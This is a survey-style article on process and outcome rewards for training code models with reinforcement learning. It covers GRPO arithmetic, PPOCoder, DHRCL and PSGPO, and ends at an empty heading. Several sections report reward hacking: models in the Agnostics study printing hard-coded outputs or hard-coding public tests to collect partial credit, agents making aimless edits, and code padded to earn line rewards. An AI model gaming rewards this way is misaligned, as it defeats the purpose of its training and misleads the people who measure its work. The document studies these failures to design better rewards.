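# Execution-grounded process rewards for code reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

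## Outcome rewards and process rewards in code reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models that write code, the score usually depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to score the intermediate steps as well. They base these scores on evidence from running code, including half-finished programs, execution records, partial database queries, and the state of a repository's tests midway through an agent's work. The groups disagree on whether the extra scores help, partly because "sparse" and "dense" each have several meanings in this literature.

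### From a task to an update

A code model starts as a language model trained on large amounts of text and code to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Researchers then train it with reinforcement learning, where they call the model the policy and one complete attempt at a task a rollout. A rollout can be a single program that answers a problem statement, or the whole run of an agent, which is a model that repeatedly opens and edits files, runs commands and reads the output until it submits its work.

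In each training cycle, the system picks a batch of tasks, and the policy produces several rollouts for each. The system tests the resulting code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents faulty code from doing damage outside it, and converts the test results into a numerical reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of high-reward rollouts more probable and those of low-reward rollouts less probable. The next cycle uses the updated policy on a new batch.

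The simplest reward is binary. It is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. An outcome-only reward is computed once per rollout, from the final test result. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) compares the binary reward with the pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of tests that a finished program passes.

### PPO, GRPO and a group of eight

A reward of 1 gives the policy little to learn from on a task it nearly always solves, but much more on a task it nearly always fails. The algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better or worse than expected a rollout or token turned out. Its sign and size determine the direction and strength of the update.

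Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), estimates the expected reward with a second network. This value model is trained alongside the policy to predict, at each point of a rollout, the reward still to come. PPO also limits each update using the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band, moving it further out does not improve the objective. A band of 0.8 to 1.2 did best in the paper's tests on simulated robots.

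With language models the value model becomes a burden. It is typically about as large as the policy, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes, and it has to make accurate predictions at every token even though the reward usually arrives only at the last one. The same paper proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. For each task GRPO samples a group of n rollouts and takes the group's own average as the expectation. Rollout i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

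A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

and every token in the rollout receives that same value.

If one program in a group of eight passes, the rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The passing program gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. Pu and colleagues show that, in general, a lone pass among n rollouts gets √(n − 1) and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). They consider this a weakness because a single lucky rollout then dominates what the policy learns from the group.

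Now suppose that none of the eight rollouts passes, making this an all-fail group. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The system has generated and tested eight rollouts, but the task contributes nothing to the update. A group in which all eight pass also contributes nothing, though the policy has less left to learn on that task.

A group gives no learning signal when its rollouts all pass or all fail, and how often this happens depends on the task's difficulty. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both a pass and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hard task with p = 0.05, Pu and colleagues put that chance at 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32. At p = 0.01, the same formula gives about 8% with eight rollouts, and reaching 80% takes about 160 rollouts of one task.

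### No signal, or one signal for every token

An all-fail group is an example of sparsity because it provides no signal. Papers often conflate sparsity with poor credit assignment, a separate problem that occurs even when the group contains a pass. Credit assignment means determining which parts of a rollout caused its result, and plain GRPO does not do this. In the group with one pass, every token of the passing program gets +2.65, including those in a redundant loop or a misleading comment. A failing program may have the right plan and a single index off by one, yet its correct lines get the same −0.38 as the wrong one.

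This problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that finds the faulty code and later makes an edit that breaks the patch, where both actions receive the same advantage.

Averaging over many groups partly corrects for poor credit assignment. A useful step should appear more often in passing rollouts than in failing ones, so its probability should rise over time even though individual updates are crude. Poor credit assignment therefore makes learning slow and noisy, whereas a group in which every rollout fails provides no training signal about its task in that round. The two problems need different remedies. Sampling 32 rollouts instead of eight makes a group with both passes and failures more likely, but it does not separate good tokens from bad ones within a rollout. A method that only divides the final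 advantage unevenly among tokens provides no signal when that advantage is zero.

### Rewards for steps

A process reward is a reward, or a share of credit, given to an intermediate step, such as a line of code, a reasoning step, or an agent's action. The scores often come from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model trained to grade steps.

*DeepSeekMath* shows how such scores enter GRPO. A PRM grades each step of each rollout in the group, and the algorithm normalises the grades by the mean and standard deviation of all the grades in the group. The advantage of a token is the sum of the normalised grades of its own step and every later one. If a rollout had three steps with normalised grades of +1.0, −0.5 and +0.2, the tokens of the first step would get +0.7, those of the second −0.3 and those of the third +0.2. Training would then make the tokens of the weak second step less likely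 and the other tokens more likely, which a single advantage per rollout cannot do, but the method depends on the grades being right.

A process reward is execution-grounded if it comes from running code, either directly or through a model whose training labels came from running code. A reward from a language model that only reads the step, without such training, is not. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, instead divides reward sources into three categories: checks by tools such as compilers and tests, comparisons with a reference solution, and learned evaluators, which include PRMs. A PRM with execution-based labels has features of the first and third categories. Its labels come from running tests, but the policy is trained on the PRM's predictions, which can be wrong for code unlike the PRM's training data.

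Even accurate step scores can do harm if their total is too large. If passing the tests earns 1 and each step earns up to 0.1, a failing run with full marks on twenty steps receives 2, while a correct run whose steps score nothing receives 1. The policy then learns to prefer the failing run. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the measured reward rises while the work gets no better. A controlled process reward prevents this by design. The designer can cap the total step reward at, say, 0.5 so that no failing run outscores a passing one, give step rewards only when the program passes, or tie them to measured progress so that busywork earns nothing. Masud and colleagues give similar advice for all auxiliary rewards and warn against weighted sums in which a good proxy score can make up for failed tests.

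### What "dense" can mean

Papers in this field call a reward dense when it gives more information than a single pass-or-fail bit, but that information can be of different kinds.

A reward can be dense in the sense that it has more levels per program. The pass-rate reward is an example, since a program that passes six of ten tests gets 0.6 instead of 0. Two failing programs can then receive different rewards, so a group in which every program fails can still provide a training signal. However, each program still gets only one reward, which all its tokens share.

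Dense can also mean that rewards arrive at each step. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a method for agents that repair repositories, rewards each step according to the change in a measure of progress, which includes the fraction of target tests fixed so far. An agent that fixes two tests and then makes no further progress would still be rewarded for the fix when it happens, even if its final patch failed. Such a reward can reduce sparsity and make credit assignment easier, provided that the measure changes when the agent makes useful progress. Reading files, for instance, can be useful but changes no test result.

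The remaining sense concerns which tokens or steps receive credit. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains models to write a whole suite of unit tests at once. It executes each test, counts the additional faults that test detects, and assigns this contribution to the tokens that wrote it. The complete suite still earns a reward, but a duplicate test no longer receives as much credit as a useful one. Li and colleagues likewise keep the final test result as their only source of reward, but at a few selected steps of an agent's run they replace the advantage that all steps would otherwise share.

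When someone reports that "dense rewards" helped or failed to help, they may mean finer scores for whole programs, such as pass rates, or rewards for single steps. If pass rates gave a disappointing result, rewards for single steps might still have worked.

### Why software agents still train on outcomes

Outcome-only training remained common in 2025 and 2026 for agents that work on whole repositories. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists nine methods for automated software engineering and labels seven of them "Outcome". By contrast, it labels nine of the sixteen methods that write a single program "Process". The labels are rough, since one of the seven, SWE-RL, scores a patch by its similarity to a reference and runs no tests, as Masud and colleagues point out. Still, a year later Li and colleagues described the rewards in recent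 training systems for software agents as sparse and attached to the whole run.

A well-documented example is *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent that Together AI and the Agentica research team built from the openly available model Qwen3-32B. It trained on about 4,500 real software problems, each packaged with its repository and environment in a container image. The agent could run shell commands, search, edit files and submit a patch. Its reward was 1 if the patch passed a selected sample of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The sample included tests that the patch should fix and tests that already passed and should continue to pass. Training used only reinforcement learning and took six days on 64 H100 GPUs.

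The team said it used a 0/1 reward "to keep things simple", and simplicity has practical value at this scale. Each training iteration launched 512 containers at once, eight rollouts for each of 64 tasks. With other experiments running in parallel, the load crashed the software that managed the containers, and the team had to rebuild that part of the system. Running the tests after each agent action would have multiplied the work.

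Some researchers also favor outcome rewards for the quality of their signal. Masud and colleagues regard test execution as the most faithful reward for repairing repositories, because success in that task ultimately means that the patch works. Pu and colleagues go further and argue that partial-credit and step-level rewards are imperfect proxies, which the policy learns to optimize instead of the task. In their view, researchers adopted these rewards because they sampled too few rollouts, and larger groups would have supplied the missing signal. This argument addresses reward sparsity better than credit assignment, which larger groups improve only through averaging.

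Together AI's account shows signs of both problems. When the team trained on two other collections of tasks, the agent improved little, and often no rollout in the group solved a high share of the tasks. The binary reward evidently needed tasks of suitable difficulty. The team also found that an agent could write a correct patch early, then alter unrelated files and still pass, and that rewarding such runs reinforced the aimless steps until training collapsed. To fix this, the team excluded from the update any run that hit its limit on length, steps or time, so that only deliberate submissions counted. This is a coarse form of credit assignment because it keeps or drops whole runs.

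Their version of GRPO also differs from the formula above. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. In the group of eight with one pass, the passing rollout would get +1 and each failing one about −0.14. If every rollout in a group fails, they all still get zero.

### Scores and fair comparisons

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, DeepSWE reached a pass@1 of 42.2% and a pass@16 of 71.0%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. For a single task with success probability p and independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark reports the average over tasks. Had every task carried the same 42.2% chance, pass@16 would have come out near 100%. The actual 71.0% means that on 29% of the tasks all sixteen runs failed, and on training tasks that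 hard a group of eight would usually be an all-fail group. (The 59% that Together AI gives as its headline result is a different quantity again: other models and generated tests chose one patch out of sixteen candidates.)

A software agent trained with an outcome-only reward improved its pass@1 on a validation set from 23% to 42% over 200 training steps. This is good evidence that an outcome-only reward can train such an agent, but the team did not train a second agent with a process reward, so the result is no evidence that a process reward would have done worse. Testing that requires a controlled comparison that changes only the reward and keeps the model, data, rollouts and training budget fixed.

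Many process rewards require extra computation, which complicates comparisons with outcome rewards. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 rollouts with plain GRPO and again with their own method, which runs additional branches to estimate the value of single steps. GRPO reached a pass@1 of 36.4% on SWE-bench Verified using 188 processor-hours, while their method reached 41.7% using 321. In a separate comparison, GRPO trained for as long as their method on the same hardware and reached 36.7%, so the additional time accounted for very little of the gap. This comparison matched computing time but not the number of rollouts. Experimenters can't match both when a process reward needs executions of its own.

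## Fixed mixtures of proxies: compilation, similarity and running without error

Besides running tests, a computer can check whether a finished program compiles, whether it runs to the end without crashing, and how closely it resembles a working solution from the dataset. These proxies for correctness can distinguish between two programs that both fail their tests. A static composite reward adds the scores from several of these checks, with weights that stay fixed throughout training. Researchers used such mixtures before they turned to rewarding intermediate steps, and some still use them.

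### The four terms of PPOCoder

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presented an early example, PPOCoder. It used PPO and a four-term reward to train CodeT5, a code model that is small by current standards (at most 770 million parameters).

The first term comes from the tests or the compiler. If a task has unit tests, a program gets +1 for passing them all, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for failing to compile. If a task has no tests, the program gets +1 for compiling and −1 otherwise.

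The second term compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest, such as an addition inside an assignment inside a loop. Its score is the fraction of the reference solution's sub-trees that also occur in the generated program. The third term compares data-flow graphs, whose links record which variables get their values from which others. Its score is the fraction of the reference solution's links that also occur in the generated program.

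The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the pretrained model. It discourages the policy from forgetting what it already knew. With a coefficient β for the penalty, the reward at the final token is

R = R_test + R_tree + R_flow − β·R_KL

and at every earlier token it is only −β·R_KL. Shojaee and colleagues added the two matching terms because they found the compiler signal too sparse. The terms do give failing programs more varied scores, but they arrive at the end of the program, so they don't help to locate a mistake.

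### How a wrong program can win

The test term and the two matching terms have equal weight in this sum. The matching terms can add up to 2, while the difference between passing every test and failing one is only 1.3. A failing program can therefore score higher than a correct one if it is similar enough to the reference.

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the reference solution uses a loop:

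```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

One candidate uses the well-known formula instead, and is correct:

```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The other copies the reference but has a minus sign where the plus should be, so for n = 3 it returns −6 instead of 6:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
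        s = s - i
    return s
```

PPOCoder's formula would score the two candidates roughly as follows, before the KL penalty:

| Term | Formula (correct) | Near-copy (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | +1 | −0.3 |
| Syntax-tree match | about 0.25 | about 0.75 |
| Data-flow match | about 0 | 1 |
| Total | about 1.25 | about 1.45 |

In the tree scores here, each node and everything beneath it form one sub-tree. The near-copy's wrong operator prevents a match only in the sub-trees that contain it. It doesn't lower the data-flow match, because the data-flow graph records where values come from but not what the program does with them. The correct program has no loop and no running total, so it shares little with the reference. If the task had no tests, both programs would get +1 for compiling, and the wrong one would score 2.75 against 1.25 for the correct one.

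The published results show a large gain on what the reward measured directly. In one experiment, the model filled in the last 25 tokens of a Python function, with no tests available. The share of completions that compiled rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share identical to the original code barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. Shojaee and colleagues take the steady similarity scores as a sign that the model had not simply switched to trivial code that compiles. That seems fair, but without tests nobody knows how many more completions worked.

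On APPS, a set of programming problems that does have tests, PPOCoder raised pass@1 from 1.30% to 1.74%. CodeRL, an earlier method that used test results without the similarity terms, had reached 1.71% with the same base model. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, but it gives little reason to think the effect was large. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, PPOCoder beat CodeRL by 5.2 points in pass@80, which Shojaee and colleagues attribute to PPO and the KL penalty.

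### Paying for code that runs

A trainer can avoid the bias towards one reference solution by rewarding a program for running without error. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, argue for this when almost no programs pass. The best of the three open models they tried passed all tests on only 14.3% of competition problems. In about a quarter of the failures, the program printed nothing. A program that computes the right answer but doesn't print it may be one line away from passing, yet a binary reward gives it the same 0 as a program that doesn't parse.

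Their reward gives code 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed. They weight this score by 0.6 and add a security score, weighted by 0.4, from a tool that scans for risky code. A program that only prints "0" would score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 out of 1 if it failed every test and the scan found nothing risky.

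A policy rewarded for running without error can learn to write programs that run but ignore the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write in less common programming languages, normally with a binary reward. They also tried giving a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without error but gave wrong output, while keeping the reward of 1 for passing every test. During training on Lua, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. In the outputs they inspected, the model often labelled its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a hard-coded "0".

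GRPO can give the small reward for running without error as much weight as the reward of 1 for passing. Suppose that none of eight programs passes and only one runs without error, so the rewards are one 0.2 and seven 0s. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the program that runs gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get under the binary reward. Reducing the 0.2 to 0.02 would not change the advantages in such a group. On hard tasks, where groups without a pass are common, the policy would get many updates that favour running without error and few that favour solving the problem.

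Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with this reward twice, and compared both runs with their main binary-reward model:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, pass@1 | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

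The drop on LiveCodeBench could partly be chance, since two more binary-reward runs with the same settings scored 19.87% and 21.58%. The drop on the held-out Codeforces problems, which came from the same source as the training data, is much larger. Together with the hard-coded outputs, it is convincing evidence that the partial reward did harm. The team also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, but models tended to hard-code those tests, and the team kept the binary reward.

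Sijwali and Saha have much weaker evidence for partial credit. After training with their reward, one model passed at least one test on one of 20 problems, while the other versions passed no tests. They present the result as a pilot, and they did no run that changed only the reward from staged to binary. The mean rewards they report also don't fit their formula. If 60% of a model's programs parse and all are free of security warnings, the mean should be at least 0.47, but they give 0.41.

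### A mixture whose weights change

A program has to parse before it can run, and run before it can pass a test. In *DHRCL*, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) argue that fixed mixtures ignore this order. Their method keeps the usual components of a composite reward but changes the weights in three stages. It computes four scores between 0 and 1: the fraction of the code that is free of syntax errors, whether the program runs without error, the fraction of tests passed, and the similarity of its syntax tree to a reference.

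The pass rate always counts in full. In the first stage the syntax score also counts in full, and the method multiplies the other two by α, the average syntax score of the current batch:

r = r_pass + r_syntax + α·(r_exec + r_tree)

If half of the code in a batch is well formed, a program earns only 0.5 for running. The second stage gives full weight to running without error, and the third to tree similarity. In both stages, α becomes the batch average of the skill in focus, which in the third stage is the pass rate. The method decides when to change stages by fitting a straight line to the last eight validation scores. If the line shows no clear upward trend at two successive checks, the next stage starts from the best checkpoint of the current one.

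DHRCL also changes how it weights a program's tokens in the update over the course of training. In the syntax stage it gives more weight to tokens that were likely under the policy, and in the final stage to unlikely ones. Between these stages, all tokens count equally. Wang and colleagues stress that a token's probability does not measure whether the token is correct, so this weighting isn't credit assignment based on execution.

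The similarity score still favours near-copies. It equals 1 − e/n, where e is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other and n is the total number of nodes in both. In the example above, the near-copy and the reference have about 24 nodes each and differ by one edit, so the near-copy gets 1 − 1/48, or 0.98. The correct formula has about 15 nodes and needs at least nine edits, so it gets at most 0.77. In DHRCL's final stage the correct program would still score much higher overall, because the minus sign would make the near-copy fail nearly every test. But a near-copy with a subtler fault that passed nine tests out of ten would get 0.9 + 0.98 = 1.88 from the two main terms, while the correct formula would get at most 1.77.

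Unlike many proposals for composite rewards, this one comes with outcome-only baselines. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each reward on the same problems, with the same number of rollouts and the same maximum number of training iterations. They repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged pass@1 over six benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8% |
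| Binary | 47.9% |
| Pass rate | 48.4% |
| Four scores, fixed sum | 49.1% |
| Four scores, stages of fixed length | 49.6% |
| Full DHRCL | 50.3% |

The standard deviations are 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the 2.4-point lead over the binary reward is unlikely to be noise. The binary reward alone had added 3.1 points. The fixed sum also beat the binary reward, which seems to conflict with the Agnostics result, but the fixed-sum run also used DHRCL's token weighting. Qwen3-8B's programs ran without error about 75% of the time before training, so running without error gave a dummy program less of an advantage here. The pass rate also rewarded partly correct programs more than dummies.

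Other ablations removed one part at a time. With the schedule and token weighting in place, rewarding the pass rate alone gave 48.4%. Adding the syntax and execution scores raised this to 49.7%, and tree similarity added the last 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues think the similarity term mainly makes the code more like the reference, and that the extra passes may be a side benefit. The full method fell to 49.4% without token weighting and to 49.2% with the weighting order reversed.

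Compared with the binary reward, DHRCL reduced the share of programs with syntax errors, runtime errors or timeouts from 20.1% to 13.6%. Most of that reduction was matched by an increase in programs that ran but gave the wrong answer, which rose by 4.1 percentage points, while correct programs rose by only 2.4.

DHRCL's clearest benefit was speed. It reached the binary run's final validation score in about half as many iterations and with 55% of the GPU time. Far more of its groups contributed to each update, because only 20% had nearly identical rewards, compared with 66% under the binary reward. Its lead in pass@1 shrank with model size, from 2.7 points at 4 billion parameters to 1.9 points at 14 billion.

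### Spreading a mixture over tokens

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, May 2026) presents a framework that keeps the weights fixed but tries to attach the scores to particular tokens. It gives unit tests a weight of 0.7, and syntax, data-flow match and the findings of a linter 0.1 each. A linter scans code for likely mistakes and poor style, and the framework traces each problem the linter reports back to the tokens responsible. A grammar checker flags invalid tokens while the model is still generating code.

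These weights are safer than PPOCoder's. If every score runs from 0 to 1, the three proxies together can add at most 0.3, which is less than the 0.7 for passing the tests. But the framework spreads the test result evenly over all the code, so the largest part of the reward works like an ordinary outcome reward.

After training on 5,000 examples, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B reached a pass@1 of 65.3% on MBPP, up from 46.0%. On a version of MBPP with more tests, it reached 55.6%, up from 41.3%. In a separate experiment with robot programs, a simulator replaced the unit tests, with a weight of 0.8. The number of programs with Python errors fell from 77 out of 80 to 11, and the number that completed their task rose from 0 to 14.

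Both experiments compare the trained model with the same model before training. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues report no run with an outcome-only reward and leave ablations to future work. The gain on MBPP therefore can't show that the proxies or the token-level scores contributed. DeepSWE, which used neither, improved by about as much on a different task.

### When there is nothing to run

Masud and colleagues advise choosing the reward based on what can be checked in each task. If tests are available and take little compute to run, the reward should rest mainly on them, and similarity should be used only to guide learning when passes are rare. They call PPOCoder's fixed sum simple but fragile, because a proxy that varies a lot can outweigh a test result that rarely changes.

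For some tasks, tests are missing or weak. In code completion, the target is often a fragment that can't run on its own. In security repair, a patch may pass every available test and still leave the vulnerability open. For such tasks, Masud and colleagues accept similarity to a reference as a reward, because there may otherwise be no training signal, but not as evidence that the code is correct. They recommend checking how well the proxy tracks real success wherever both can be measured, and reporting how much the results change with the mixture weights.

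## Line-by-line reward models trained on test results

The mixtures in the previous section score finished programs, so they can rank two failing programs but can't show where either one went wrong. A line-by-line reward model tries to locate the error by scoring a program at the end of every line. Training one requires many unfinished programs, labeled to separate good beginnings from bad ones, and hiring programmers to label them would be slow and expensive.

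In October 2024 a team from ByteDance and Oregon State University produced the labels by running code instead. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes their method, PSGPO, which trains a PRM on these labels and then uses it in PPO. The team knew of no earlier work showing that a PRM could improve training on unit tests. This early result comes from two models of about 7 billion parameters that wrote each program in a single reply.

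### Labelling a line by trying to finish the program

To label the first few lines of a failed program written by the policy, PSGPO discards the rest and has the policy write up to 20 new endings. It runs each resulting program on the task's unit tests. The lines get the label +1 if any of these programs passes every test, and −1 if all 20 fail.

Labelling every line of a 30-line program this way could take 30 × 20 = 600 completions. PSGPO needs at most 100 because it finds the failing line by binary search. If the first ten lines can be completed into a program that passes the tests, so can the first nine, since the policy could write line ten again and then the same ending. The labels should therefore start at +1 and switch to −1 at most once. PSGPO checks the middle line, keeps the half that must contain the switch, and repeats, so a 30-line program needs at most five checks of 20 completions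 each.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the search with a five-line program. It starts at line 3, where one of the completions passes, so lines 1 to 3 get +1 and the failing line must be line 4 or 5. The search then tries line 4, where all 20 completions fail, so line 4 is the failing line and lines 4 and 5 get −1. The search checks two beginnings instead of five and uses at most 40 completions instead of 100, often fewer because it stops sampling as soon as one completion passes.

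The faulty `total` function from the previous section also has five lines, and its mistake is on line 4, where it subtracts instead of adding. After `s = s - i`, an ending that returns `s` fails, but one that returns `-s` passes. If the policy finds that repair within 20 tries, line 4 gets +1 and the search places the error on line 5. The first −1 therefore marks the line after which this policy found no passing ending, which may not be the line with the mistake.

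The error can also come later than the label suggests. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the task is to find the shortest string of lowercase letters that doesn't occur in any of the given passwords. The policy's program tries only one-letter strings. The search labelled the first half of the program, which reads the input and defines a helper function, as correct and gave −1 to everything from `def generate_strong_password():` onwards. That line only names a function, so it can't be the error. It got −1 because the policy failed to write a correct function after it. The trained PRM, which had not seen this program, did better than the labels. It scored the line +0.87 and the next one +0.93, and its scores turned negative only further down, among the lines that test and change the candidate string.

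Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of whether the policy can finish a program from a given beginning. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, all 20 fail 36% of the time, and PSGPO then gives −1 to a beginning that the policy can finish. If the chance is 1%, all 20 fail 82% of the time. The search can spread this error over many lines. In a 30-line program it checks line 15 first, and if all the attempts happen to fail there, lines 15 to 30 all get −1 without further checks. The opposite error can also occur. One passing attempt is enough for +1, so a beginning that the policy almost never completes can get the same reward as one it almost always completes.

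### Two uses for one scorer

PSGPO starts with an outcome-only PPO run, saving the policy at four points. Each saved version writes several programs for every coding problem, and the search labels their lines, so the PRM learns from the kinds of programs it will later score. The PRM begins as a copy of the value model from that run, and training minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the labels.

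In mathematics, a model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps, so researchers often use PRMs to check the steps of solutions that look right. Dai and colleagues argue that such checks matter less for code, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass several unit tests. They instead use the PRM to help the policy on programs that fail.

One way is to reward each line. Let s_m be the PRM's score for the first m lines of a program, T the number of lines, and λ a weight. The policy then receives

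λ · s_m / T

at the end of line m. The test result still arrives at the end of the program, as 1 or 0, together with a KL penalty like the one in PPOCoder. For a failing program λ is 0.25. With perfect predictions, each of the first three lines in the five-line example would earn 0.25 × 1 / 5 = 0.05, and each of the last two would lose 0.05, for a total of 0.05. A program that went wrong in its first line would total −0.25. An outcome-only reward gives both programs 0.

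Placing these rewards at the ends of lines was tricky with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models, because its tokenizer often combines a line break and the character before it, such as a colon, into a single token. The team rewarded only the 50 most frequent tokens that contain a line break, so some lines got no score.

The other use is to initialise PPO's value model, which predicts the reward still to come. A PRM trained on these labels makes a very similar prediction, since it estimates whether the policy can still finish the program. Starting the value model as a copy of the PRM should therefore give better estimates for unfinished programs from the first update. This doesn't change the reward, so it gives the policy nothing new to exploit.

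### How PSGPO limits the line rewards

Without the division by T, a policy could exploit line rewards by writing more lines. Suppose the PRM scores every line of a failing ten-line program at +0.9. The program would receive 0.25 × 10 × 0.9 = 2.25, more than the 1 for passing the tests, and a 100-line version would receive 22.5. With the division, the program receives 0.225 at any length.

The policy could also collect points by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code. A comment never makes a program harder to finish, so the labelling procedure would give it +1 wherever the code above it can still be completed. For example, a program with five good lines followed by five bad ones totals 0, but putting ten comments after the good lines would raise the total to 0.25 × (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.125. Dai and colleagues prevent this by labelling comments 0, so the example's line scores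 still sum to 0 however many comments the policy adds.

These rules don't remove every incentive to pad. Ten harmless assignments to unused variables would earn the same 0.125 as the comments, because they count as code. Comments can also still reduce a penalty. A program with two good lines and eight bad ones gets −0.15, but with ten added comments it gets −0.075, because the same sum is divided by 20 lines instead of 10.

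PSGPO's weights limit the effect of such tricks. If the PRM's scores stay between −1 and +1, a failing program can earn at most 0.25 from its lines. For a passing program, λ drops to 0.025, so its reward is at least 1 − 0.025 = 0.975. Any passing program therefore scores at least 0.725 higher than any failing one, before the KL penalty.

Passing programs would outscore failing ones even with a weight of 0.25, since the lowest reward for a pass would then be 0.75. The smaller weight of 0.025 matters when both programs pass. With a weight of 0.25, their rewards could differ by up to 0.5, and the policy could gain a good deal by writing code that the PRM scores highly. The smaller weight limits that difference to 0.05. PSGPO therefore gives more weight to the steps of failing programs, whereas some later methods reward steps only when the code passes.

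### What each use added

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size, on a private collection that includes about 30,000 coding problems with unit tests. They ran PPO four times per model, with neither use of the PRM, with each one alone, and with both. The main benchmarks are HumanEval (164 short handwritten problems), MBPP, and LiveCodeBench (612 problems, mostly from programming contests). All figures are pass@1 in percent:

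| Model and use of the PRM | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome only | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 1.4 |
| + value initialisation | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 1.7 |
| + line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 1.1 |
| + both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 1.7 |
| Doubao-Lite, outcome only | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| + value initialisation | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 | 1.9 |
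| + line rewards | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 | 2.5 |
| + both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 | 1.6 |

Combining line rewards with value initialisation raised LiveCodeBench scores by 2.6 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Doubao-Lite, or about 16 and 10 more problems solved. For Qwen, value initialisation alone added 2.1 of the 2.6 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on line rewards. But for Doubao-Lite, value initialisation alone added nothing on this benchmark, and line rewards alone added 0.7 points.

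Scores barely changed on hard problems, where an outcome-only reward gives the policy the least to learn from. Qwen went from 1.4% to 1.7%, and Doubao-Lite from 1.7% to 1.6%. Qwen's gain came mostly from easy problems, which rose from 60.9% to 66.3%, and Doubao-Lite's from medium ones, which rose from 7.2% to 12.0%. On medium problems, outcome-only training lowered Qwen's score from 16.5% before reinforcement learning to 13.7%, and adding both uses of the PRM brought it back up only to 15.3%.

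Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each score averages ten answers per problem, which reduces random variation from sampling answers but not from training, and Dai and colleagues report no repeated training runs. In the Agnostics experiments, random variation in training alone moved scores by up to three points. Still, using both beat the outcome-only run on all three benchmarks for both models, which would be unlikely if the PRM had no effect.

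It is less certain that the line labels produced the benefit of initialising the value model from the PRM. The PRM began as the value model of a completed outcome-only run, so any value model copied from it had already been trained for a full run. Starting a new run from the old value model, without the labels, would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the earlier training, but the team reports no such run.

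The comparison also leaves out the computation used for labelling. Qwen trained for about 300 steps with batches of 4,096, or roughly 1.2 million rollouts. Its PRM learned from 165,000 programs, and locating the failing line in each required a set of 20 completions that all failed, so labelling took at least 3.3 million completions, although these are shorter than whole programs. The team also labelled many programs that it later discarded. An outcome-only run could have used the same computation for more rollouts per problem, as Pu and colleagues would recommend, but these results don't show how it would have compared.

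Dai and colleagues also let each version of Doubao-Lite try the training problems up to 30 times. The version that used the PRM in both ways solved nearly 4% more of them than the outcome-only version. This fits their explanation that the PRM helped the policy explore, but it doesn't show whether the policy would solve more new problems, since it had trained on these.

### Choosing programs to learn from

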